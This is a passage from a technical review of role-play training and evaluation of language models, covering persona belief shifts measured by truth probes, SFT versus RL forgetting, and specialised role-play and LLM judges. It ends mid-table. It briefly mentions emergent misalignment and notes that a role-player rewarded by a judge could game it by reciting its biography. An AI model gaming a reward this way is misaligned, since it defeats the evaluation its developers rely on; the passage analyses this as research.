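Role training could also change what a model treats as true. If a model trained to play Charles Darwin came to accept Victorian physics, it might mark a correct modern answer as wrong. Its errors would then tend to match the character's views instead of being spread across all kinds of questions.

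In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a change inside Llama-3.3-70B using truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

They tested 15 personas, ten of them historical figures. For each, they wrote statements that are false but that the figure would probably have believed. For Darwin, one was that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave the model each persona in four ways:

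- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt
- SFT with LoRA on 300 questions answered in character
- Open Character Training, the heavier method from Maiya and colleagues.

They also trained a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. This can make a model behave maliciously far outside the subject of that data, an effect called emergent misalignment.

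The table compares the three kinds of training on Llama. The first column of figures shows how far training moved false statements towards the "true" end of the scale. The other columns show how often the model maintained a false claim when challenged and how often it used one in later reasoning.

| Training | Shift in truth score | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
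| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Prompting also changed what the model said without changing its truth scores much. After persona SFT, the model gave its identity in character 98% of the time but seldom defended the character's false beliefs. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When the user says that many experts disagree, it replies, still in character, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdraws the claim.

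The heavier character training went further. The model defended false claims more often and also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The probe evidence is less certain. The 0.12 shift seems to come from a layer of the network where, in the researchers' own check, a probe could not reliably tell true from false in a chat. At a deeper layer, where the probe worked, its score for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.20 more than its score for other falsehoods on the same topics. Persona SFT produced no such difference.

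The emergent misalignment figures come from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are only roughly comparable with the other figures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model "believes" it.

These results suggest that light role training is unlikely to replace an evaluator's knowledge with a character's beliefs, though heavier training might. However, the researchers tested the trained personas while still using the character's system prompt, and an evaluator would normally have a different prompt. It is also unclear how much would change with a commercial data set many times larger than 300 examples.

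### Why SFT may change a model more than RL

Whatever the mechanism, the risk that role training interferes with judgement probably depends on how far it moves the model from its starting point. SFT can move a model a long way because it trains on text from other sources. In role training, this text is often lines from a novel or from a larger model, which the model being trained might almost never have written itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and training makes the better ones more likely, so a response the model would never write can't be rewarded.

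Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance between the original model π₀ and the trained model π by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x* and possible outputs *y*, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence was averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the original and trained models give every output the same probability, and it grows quickly when the trained model rarely writes something that the original often writes.

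Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants a model to sound like Ron, and that its replies can open in only three ways.

| Opening | Original model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something formal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Come on, Harry" | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| "Blimey, Harry" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Both trained models open in character 90% of the time. The RL reward is the same for both informal openings, so the RL model still uses "Come on" four times as often as "Blimey". Nearly all the SFT examples use "Blimey", so the SFT model also learns to favor that word, although the task didn't require it. The divergence from the original model is 0.51 after RL and 1.79 after SFT.

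Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicted forgetting better than any other measure they tried. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. With RL, the model improved on the new task and kept nearly all its earlier abilities, while SFT brought similar gains but caused substantial forgetting. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

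The image classifier allowed a more direct test, because many different labels counted as correct. The researchers chose the correct labels that would keep the model's outputs closest to the original. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so in that experiment the forgetting came from the choice of targets, not from SFT itself. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) supports this conclusion. It limited how far SFT could change two models with about 3 billion parameters, and they learned the new task well while their general performance stayed close to its original level.

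*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with RL than with SFT, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. SFT still caused more forgetting than RL when it used correct answers written by the original model. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which suggests that the training examples need to be updated as the model changes.

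Their explanation uses both directions of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimises the divergence from the target distribution to the model, while RL minimises the divergence from the model to the target. SFT therefore pushes the model to cover everything in the training data. RL mainly makes the model less likely to write things that are improbable under the target distribution.

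Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with one bell-shaped curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took some probability away from the old curve to cover the new one, while reinforcement learning (RL) moved the new curve and barely changed the old one. But when the simulated model had only one curve to move, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. So RL's advantage in the simulation depended on the model being able to separate old and new behaviour.

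### SFT doesn't always cause forgetting

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the difference comes from poorly chosen training settings. They found that a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, often preserved earlier abilities with little downside. Smaller batches also helped, because they allow more updates in the same number of passes through the training data.

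On science questions, the SFT settings that scored highest on the new task raised the score by 36.8 percentage points but lowered general ability by 8.5 points. A gentler run raised the score by 34.6 points and lowered general ability by only 1.4. On tool use, a gentler run scored about one point lower on the new task than the highest-scoring settings, but its general ability was nine points higher.

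They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched RL's gain on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but in their tests the model did not perform as well on the new task.

However, better settings didn't solve the problem for bar-exam questions. SFT gained 23.3 points on them but lost 9.9 points of general ability, while a method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost only 5.4. So the source of the training examples still seems to matter for some tasks.

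These findings show that the choice between SFT and RL doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. They are consistent with the link between KL divergence and forgetting, since gentler SFT may simply move the model less. None of these experiments involved role-play, but they suggest that choosing settings by role-play quality alone may greatly reduce a model's general ability while barely improving its role-play.

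### How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could distinguish between most of these explanations by running a role-tuned model and its starting model on the same speaker-recognition items under several conditions. The researcher would look for changes in the gap between the two models, because a clearer prompt may help both.

| Observation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes with a clearer prompt or a solved example | The model misread the task |
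| The extra errors are nearly all unusable answers | The model lost the answer format |
| The model writes less reasoning, but is as accurate as before when it reasons fully | Training suppressed written reasoning |
| Errors lean towards the views of the characters in the training data | The model adopted a character's beliefs |
| The model also does worse on unrelated logic problems, whatever the prompt or format | Training overwrote weights needed for reasoning |

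Suppose the starting model scores 45% and the role-tuned model 39%. If showing both models a solved example raises their scores to 52% and 51%, the role-tuned model probably still had the ability and had misread the task. If their scores rise to 52% and 46%, the example helped both models equally, and something other than misreading the task caused the gap.

Some of the results could be misleading. A solved example may show the model the right format as well as the task, so the researcher should count unusable answers separately. Asking for a single letter removes the need for JSON but may also remove the written reasoning, so it would be better to let the model reason freely and then ask for the letter.

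A model that has stopped writing out its working will do badly on the logic problems even if its weights still support the reasoning. The researcher could start each answer with the opening words of an analysis, and compare the role-tuned model with the starting model only when both write a full one. If the role-tuned model still does worse, brief retraining on other logic problems would show whether the ability is easy to recover. The starting model should get the same retraining, because otherwise the researcher couldn't tell recovered ability from new learning.

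## Can a model trained to judge role-play beat a general one?

Developers can train a model on people's judgements of role-play, such as which of two replies is better, instead of training it to write a character's lines. Small models trained on such judgements have beaten much larger general ones. The strongest result comes from RoleRM, a model with 8 billion parameters from December 2025. On its developers' benchmark, it matched human choices 88.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o and 67.6% for GPT-5. Other specialised judges have smaller leads or none, and some leads depend on help that a judge wouldn't have in ordinary use.

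### How RoleRM learns from rankings

For *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, trained annotators reviewed about 35,000 conversations. They read the character's profile and the dialogue so far, then ranked five candidate replies from best to worst by overall impression. Their guidelines favoured replies that showed personality and advanced the story, and penalised replies that were inconsistent with the character, repeated earlier lines or ran past about 80 words.

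A ranking of five replies contains ten pairs. The researchers first trained only on neighbouring replies, such as first against second, but training was unstable, which they attribute to the weak signal from replies that differ so little. Comparing the best and worst replies with the rest, or using all ten pairs, worked better. Results improved again when the researchers removed uncertain rankings and had several experts recheck the best and worst replies in those cases. The final training set had about 205,000 pairs from these rankings, 50,000 examples from public role-play datasets and roughly 106,000 general preference pairs.

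RoleRM is a reward model, so it reads a conversation *x* and a reply *y* and outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), instead of text. The researchers built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. That model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers reply *y*_w to reply *y*_l:

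$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for each pair is −log *P*, where *y*_w is the reply that the annotators preferred.

Suppose Harry says that Malfoy is up to something, and the model gives one reply from Ron a reward of 2.0 and another a reward of 0.8. The difference of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability that a person prefers the first reply. The loss is 0.26 if the annotators did prefer it and 1.46 if they preferred the other. Training pushes the two rewards further apart in the first case, and pushes much harder in the opposite direction in the second.

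The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the model can't lower it by learning what the two replies have in common. SFT on a character's lines doesn't prevent the model from lowering its loss this way.

### RoleRM against general models

Each RoleRMBench item is a conversation with two possible final replies. A judge is right if it picks the reply that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The overall score is the average of the scores in seven categories. For chat models such as GPT-4o, the researchers tried asking the model to choose between the replies and asking it to rate each one separately, and reported the better result.

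The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the judges.

| Judge | Type | Average | Role consistency | Instruction following | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Role-play reward model, 8B | 88.3 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 88.2 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | General reward model | 70.6 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM | General reward model | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
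| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 69.1 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted general model | 67.6 | 66.2 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted general model | 65.2 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | General reward model | 65.1 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| CharacterRM | Role-play reward model | 61.1 | 56.3 | 72.0 | 55.9 |

GPT-5-mini averaged 70.1% on the six categories other than narrative. Even a perfect score on narrative would have given it an overall average of only 74.4%.

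RoleRM beat internlm2-20b-reward by 17.7 percentage points. The paper describes the lead as over 24%, which is a relative figure. The published percentages imply about 431 test pairs, with between 50 and 71 in each category. On a test of that size, 17.7 points is more than six standard errors. Leads within a single category are less certain. On role consistency, for example, RoleRM beat the best general model by 9.9 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors.

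The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM is the best evidence of the effect of specialised training. The Allen Institute for AI built this general reward model from the same Llama model as RoleRM, and it scored 23 points lower. Size and starting model can't explain that gap, so it probably comes mainly from the preference data. The institute's 70-billion-parameter version scored 66.4%, so making the model almost nine times larger added little.

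GPT-5 was no better overall than the older GPT-4o. It scored 11 points higher on instruction following, as expected of a stronger general model, but 5 points lower on attractiveness. All the general chat models in the test date from August 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but becoming more capable in general doesn't seem to automatically bring a model's role-play preferences closer to the annotators'.

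### RoleRM's home advantage

Part of RoleRM's lead may come from how its developers built the benchmark. They kept the training and test examples separate, but both sets draw on the same four collections (CoSER, RoleMRC, CharacterBench and CharacterEval), and the same seven categories guided the annotators for both. RoleRM learned this team's standards from hundreds of thousands of pairs, while GPT-4o had a short prompt listing the qualities to consider. The prompt didn't mention verbosity, which the annotators also considered when labelling the test pairs.

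RoleRM could also have learned a shortcut. The preferred replies in the test are human writing that the general model DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrased to make its style less distinctive, while DeepSeek also wrote rejected replies from scratch. The researchers seem to have built some of the training pairs in a similar way, so RoleRM may have learned to spot traces of human authorship that survived the rephrasing. Disagreement among annotators fell from 14.2% to 2.8% after the rephrasing, which suggests that the most distracting differences in style were gone, though subtler ones could remain.

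The test pairs are also unusually clear. An automatic filter and then human reviewers cut an initial pool of 1,000 pairs to 172. A pair stayed in only if one reply was better on at least one quality and no worse on the others. In ordinary conversation, one reply may be funnier and the other more faithful to the character, so RoleRM would probably agree with people less often.

CharacterRM shows that a specialised judge can do badly on another team's test. Its developers made it for CharacterEval, an earlier Chinese role-play benchmark. On RoleRMBench it scored below GPT-4o, GPT-5 and ten general reward models, and its 52.5% on safety was close to chance. Its Chinese training data may have lowered its scores, or its annotators may have had different standards. RoleRM could also lose accuracy on another team's benchmark, but its developers tested it only on their own.

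### CharacterJudge and its hints

CharacterJudge scores replies instead of choosing between them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind PersonaEval, collected replies for *CharacterBench* from seven models playing 3,956 characters. Human annotators scored 22,859 samples, each on a single quality such as memory or human-likeness. The researchers then made CharacterJudge by training Qwen2-7B-Chat on 19,609 of these samples to predict the human score from the profile, conversation and reply.

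For most qualities, the judge also receives a hint, which the researchers call a target. If a user asks a character from 17th-century England about computers, for example, the target is the part of the profile that places the character in that period, so the judge knows the reply should be consistent with it.

The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with the human scores on the Chinese test data. The CharacterJudge figures are for a single answer. Voting over ten answers raised its average with targets from 0.64 to 0.68.

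| Judge | Average | Memory | Factual accuracy | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterJudge, with targets | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4, with targets | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, with targets | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| CharacterJudge, no targets | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4, no targets | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
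| GPT-4o, no targets | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

With targets, CharacterJudge clearly beat both general models. Without them, its average lead over GLM-4 shrank to 0.06 in Chinese and 0.01 in English, and it did much worse than either general model on memory and factual accuracy.

This pattern makes sense because large general models are better at finding the relevant detail in a long conversation, which judging memory requires, and at knowing the facts needed to judge accuracy. Human-likeness and engagement depend more on what the annotators found natural or interesting, which a model can learn from thousands of their scores. The researchers never give targets for these two qualities, so CharacterJudge's advantage there doesn't depend on hints.

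For CharacterBench, GPT-4, GLM-4 or people chose the target details while writing questions to test them. A spontaneous conversation has no such questions, so a larger model or a person would first have to find the relevant detail for the small judge.

CharacterJudge generalised to new characters. Half of the test set used characters absent from the training data, and the judge's correlation with human scores was about the same on both halves. However, the same seven models wrote the replies in both halves, and the annotators followed the same guidelines. The test therefore doesn't show how well the judge would match human scores for replies from a newer model, or scores based on another team's standards for good role-play.

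### When there are few human judgements

RoleRM had hundreds of thousands of training pairs. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with fewer than 10,000 and used them to train two reward models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One judges whether a reply fits the character's background and identity, and the other judges how attractive the character is in emotion, style and interaction.

With so little data, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss worked badly. The background model matched human judgments on 56.5% of test pairs and the attractiveness model on 55.1%. On characters absent from the training data, the match rates were 50.8% and 52.0%, about the same as guessing.

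Fang and colleagues changed the loss so that the model would learn more from some pairs than from others. Their reward model keeps its ability to predict text, so it has an SFT loss for each reply as well as a reward. They used the difference between these losses as a margin, *M*:

$$M = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_l) - L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - M\bigr) + 0.01\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

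In the earlier pair of replies, the rewards differ by 1.2. If the preferred reply is also easier for the model to predict, *M* might be 0.5. The preference part of the loss then rises from 0.26 to 0.40, and training pushes the rewards further apart. If the rejected reply is easier to predict, *M* might be −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.17. The model then learns less from a pair that the annotators may have mislabelled. The approach assumes that a model that predicts good role-play well can also recognise it.

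With this margin and extra training pairs that the model had selected and a larger model had partly rewritten, agreement rose to 69.4% for background and 68.2% for attractiveness. On new characters, agreement was 64.4% and 62.6%. Most of the gain came from the margin, since the extra pairs added less than two points to either average. In a separate experiment that began with 4,800 human-labelled pairs, repeatedly adding data raised average accuracy at first, but after four rounds it had returned to its starting level.

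The 0.01 term trains the judge to write role-play text while it learns to compare replies. When the researchers removed this term from the version without extra pairs, agreement fell from 68.6% to 65.0% on background and from 66.4% to 61.5% on attractiveness. So a little role training can help a judge when it accompanies training on judgements. But the margin depends on the model's ability to predict dialogue, and the term may help only by preserving that ability. The result doesn't show that learning to play characters would by itself improve a judge.

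These tests compare ChARM with simpler versions of itself, so they don't show whether it beats a prompted general model. Its judgements were still good enough to improve a role-playing model. Fang and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-32B, and five annotators preferred the trained model's replies to those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Doubao character model in a test with 200 samples.

### Matching a speaker to a biography

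The specialised judges whose task is closest to PersonaEval's identify a film character from dialogue. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read a conversation and choose the speaker's biography from three. They used 5,660 film dialogues, most of them for training, and for the wrong options they picked biographies that resembled the right one. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026), they changed the training to compute the loss only on the answer and to show each example three times, with the options in a different order each time, so that the model couldn't rely on an option's position.

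The researchers also varied what the judge could see of the other person in the conversation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 33.3%. The human raters saw a mix of dialogue from films and from a fine-tuned model. The last column shows the 2026 judge's accuracy on dialogue that an untuned Llama wrote from the biographies.

| Visible information about the other speaker | 2025 judge, film dialogue | 2026 judge, film dialogue | Human raters, mixed dialogue | 2026 judge, untuned Llama's dialogue |
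|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and lines | 82.0 | 91.4 | 50.9 | 93.6 |
| Biography only | 80.5 | 88.5 | 44.9 | 96.3 |
| Lines only | 58.8 | 66.7 | 47.4 | 93.9 |
| Neither | 57.7 | 62.1 | 35.1 | 97.1 |

The revised training may not account for all of the improvement from the first judge to the second. The 2025 test covered both speakers in each dialogue, while the 2026 test appears to have covered only one.

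The judges seem to be much better at this task than people. With everything visible, the 2025 judge scored 82.0% on film dialogue and 59.4% on the fine-tuned model's dialogue, both higher than the human raters' 50.9% on a mixture of the two. The human figures come from 360 assessments by native English speakers recruited online. Afterwards, the raters said that several biographies often fitted and that a small detail decided their choice. People outscored the models in PersonaEval, but that advantage doesn't extend to every kind of speaker recognition.

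However, the judge may not need to recognise how a character talks. The 2026 judge's accuracy on film dialogue fell from 91.4% to 66.7% when it could no longer see the other speaker's biography. The biographies of two characters from the same film often share details. In *12 Monkeys*, James Cole's biography mentions his psychiatrist, Dr. Railly, and hers mentions diagnosing James Cole. A judge that sees her biography could pick out his without reading any dialogue.

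Some of the 2025 results support this explanation. When the researchers paired film characters with invented ordinary people, the other speaker's biography slightly lowered the judge's accuracy instead of raising it. The scores of 62.1% and 66.7% are therefore probably better measures of how well the 2026 judge recognises a speaker from conversation alone.

The last column of the table shows another weakness. The 2026 judge was most accurate on dialogue from the untuned Llama, which tended to copy phrases from the biographies. In 41% of these dialogues, the speaker used at least one rare word from their own biography, compared with 6% of film dialogues. When an untuned model played a glider pilot whose biography praised the sport's camaraderie, it wrote, "I can attest to the power of teamwork and camaraderie." A fine-tuned model given the same character wrote about engine trouble, which sounds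 more like a pilot.

The judge is right to match the copied phrase to the pilot's biography, but a developer would be wrong to assume that a recognisable character is a well-played one. If the role-player were rewarded for the judge's accuracy, it could increase its reward by reciting its biography. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore measured copying separately. The 2025 judge was less extreme. It did better on copied dialogue than on film dialogue only when it couldn't see the other speaker's biography.

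Neither study reports how well an untuned Llama 3.1 8B or a larger general model performs as the judge, so the results show that a small trained model can do this task, but not how much the training helped or whether a general model would have done just as well.

### The difference from role training

All these judges were trained on judgements. RoleRM and ChARM were trained on which reply people preferred, CharacterJudge on the scores people gave, and the biography judges on which answer was right. CharacterJudge was trained in much the same way as a role-tuned model, but to produce scores, so training directly corrected its mistakes as a judge. By contrast, ByteDance's character models, which recognised speakers less well than the models they started from, were trained mainly to hold conversations in character.

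RoleRM and CoSER's 8-billion-parameter role-player started from the same model, and both learned from CoSER's dialogues. The role-player learned to reproduce the characters' lines and gave no usable answers on PersonaEval, while RoleRM learned to prefer better replies to worse ones and scored highest on its benchmark. But the two models were tested on different benchmarks, and RoleRM also trained on a large set of human rankings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training target.

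Occhipinti and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of film dialogues, some to write a character's lines and one to identify the speaker. They didn't report how well the line-writing copies identify speakers. Testing both kinds of copy and the untuned Llama on speaker identification would show how each kind of training affects that ability.

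## What does training on judgements do to a judge's reasoning?

Training on judgements usually makes a small model a better judge, but it can also make the model depend on one prompt format or on clues that happened to predict the right verdict in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from judges of general text, such as a chatbot's answers to questions, because researchers have trained many more of these than judges of role-play.

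### Four early judges

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges from 2023. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. Their developers had trained them with SFT on judgements, mostly written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and had published a test set in the same style for each judge. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on every test set. The first three columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels, and the last shows correlation with the reference scores.

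| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Each judge came fairly close to GPT-4 on its own test set, and Prometheus beat GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote the reference labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so high scores there show that a small model can predict GPT-4's verdicts. People labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, where GPT-4 led PandaLM by 6.8 points and Auto-J by 3.3.

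The judges did worse in formats they had not been trained on. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers, it gave the right verdict on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it reached 54.2%. Prometheus could therefore tell good answers from bad ones better than its first result suggested.

The worst results came from LLMBar, a test that pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't but reads better. On Neighbor, one of its four adversarial sets, JudgeLM-7B chose the right answer 23.1% of the time and GPT-4 64.2%. All four tuned judges scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, on all four sets. This suggests that the tuned judges often preferred the wrong answer because it was more polished.

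Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to apply specific criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety. Rewriting the prompt for the new criterion barely changed Auto-J's accuracy on factual errors and toxic content. They take this as a sign that it could no longer follow instructions. But in their results for SALAD-Bench, a safety test, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

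When told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format and wrote no reasoning first. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help either, and lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. But the examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on that test by 11 points, so the drop is weak evidence of damage from tuning. The failure to reason first is stronger evidence, because GPT-3.5 did reason when asked and gained 5.6 points.

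### Had the judges become classifiers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge had become a "task-specific classifier". A classifier doesn't need to understand new instructions or write out its reasoning, so this would explain most of the failures.

To test the idea, they trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that could return only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that is suited to classification rather than writing. On the JudgeLM test, the three judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively, so Vicuna's ability to write added almost nothing on familiar data. DeBERTa fell well behind on the Auto-J test, possibly because it could read only 512 tokens and many of those items are longer.

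Huang and colleagues then compared the judges' verdicts using F1, which combines precision (the share of a judge's verdicts of a given kind that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases of that kind that it finds). When one judge's verdicts served as the answer key for another's, F1 was 83 to 85 between any two of the new judges and 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. The new judges scored only 68 to 72 against the test's actual labels. They agreed with one another more than with the right answers, so they probably shared many of their mistakes, as one would expect if all three had learned the same superficial patterns.

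However, this experiment can't show that tuning destroyed an ability, because Huang and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-4, not with their starting models. PandaLM's starting model was the original LLaMA, which had no instruction training, so it may never have been able to reason about a comparison or apply a new criterion. Vicuna might also have preferred the polished wrong answers in LLMBar before anyone trained it to judge.

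### Passing doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues propose a cascade, in which the tuned judge handles the cases it is confident about and GPT-4 handles the rest. They measure confidence by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. For a verdict of *T* tokens, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

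where *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. If a judge's verdict is one token and it gives A 95% and B 5%, the entropy is 0.20. At 50% each it is 0.69. Huang and colleagues also subtract the starting model's entropy, to isolate the confidence that came from tuning.

They sent the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Averaged over four test sets, JudgeLM-7B scored 69.7% alone and 77.5% in this cascade. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9%, with twice as many GPT-4 calls. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing by confidence added roughly three points. Auto-J gained about as much. Subtracting the starting model's entropy made little difference on average, so a developer could probably skip that step.

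Huang and colleagues did not test the cascade on LLMBar. A judge biased toward polished answers could give wrong verdicts with high confidence there, and the cascade would then keep them.

### Comparing judges with their starting models

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the comparisons that Huang and colleagues lacked. The benchmark has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself.

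The same older families of judges again did badly. In results from early 2025, PandaLM scored 13.1%, JudgeLM-7B 25.1% and Auto-J 36.6%. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would score 25%, because it must be right in both orders, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Tan and colleagues describe such scores as below a random baseline of 50%, which is too high for a judge that can contradict itself. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons. PandaLM and JudgeLM also accepted only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

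Tuning nevertheless helped in every case where Tan and colleagues also tested the starting model.

| Starting model | Before tuning (%) | Judge-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 34.9 (Prometheus 2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 53.4 (Skywork) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3 | 57.4 (Skywork) |

Mistral-7B had chosen the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons, so much of Prometheus 2's gain probably came from no longer favouring the first answer. Skywork's gain is better evidence about reasoning. Its 8-billion-parameter version improved from 44.6% to 73.2% on mathematics and from 45.9% to 54.1% on reasoning, but stayed at 33.3% on coding.

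Reward models, which write no reasoning, did even better overall. Five of them scored between 59% and 64%, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts. One built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.3%, 21 points above the untuned model. But the scoring rule favours reward models. Because they score each answer separately, their verdicts can't change with the order of the answers, so guessing would give them 50%. On coding, all five scored between 50% and 55%, about the same as guessing.

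Prompted reasoning models did best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. Tan and colleagues also found that models judged pairs of answers about as accurately as they answered the same questions themselves. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. A judge that had lost much of its reasoning ability would therefore probably do badly on this benchmark.

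### Rewarding the right verdict

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists the training recipes of open judges. Several of the more recent recipes it lists use preference training or RL, either instead of SFT or after it. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL directly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on JudgeLM's training set of 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. The RL version started from the original model, not the SFT version.

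| Model | PandaLM test, F1 | PandaLM test, agreement (%) | JudgeLM test, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 |
| After SFT | 68.0 | 73.6 | 83.1 |
| After RL | 75.1 | 78.3 | 84.7 |

SFT on judgements made the model a better judge on both tests, and RL improved it further. On the human-labelled PandaLM test, SFT accounts for two-thirds of the total gain in agreement but only a little over half of the gain in F1. F1 appears to give wins, losses and ties equal weight here, although only about 10% of the items are ties, so RL may have helped most with rare verdicts.

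The reward in *JudgeLRM* depends on the format and the two scores, and not on what the reasoning says. The model has to write its reasoning first and then give each answer a score from 1 to 10. It earns:

- 1 point for the correct format, with penalties of 0.5 for a score outside the range and 1 for severe formatting errors
- 2 points if its scores pick the same winner as the reference scores, or −1.5 if they don't
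- 1 point if both scores match the reference exactly, or 0.6 if it picks the right winner and its scores are off by no more than 2 in total
- 0.2 points if it picks the right winner by at least as wide a margin as the reference.

Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 4. A judge that reasons in the correct format and gives 7 and 4 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6, or 3.6. If it gives 4 and 8, it gets 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. A high reward reinforces both the scores and the reasoning that preceded them. Removing the points for close scores and wide margins lowered F1 on the PandaLM test from 75.1 to 70.4.

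Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that SFT helps less where judging requires more reasoning. They divided the PandaLM test into five domains and rated how much reasoning each comparison needed. The table shows the gains in F1.

| Domain | Items needing reasoning (%) | Gain from SFT | RL's lead over SFT |
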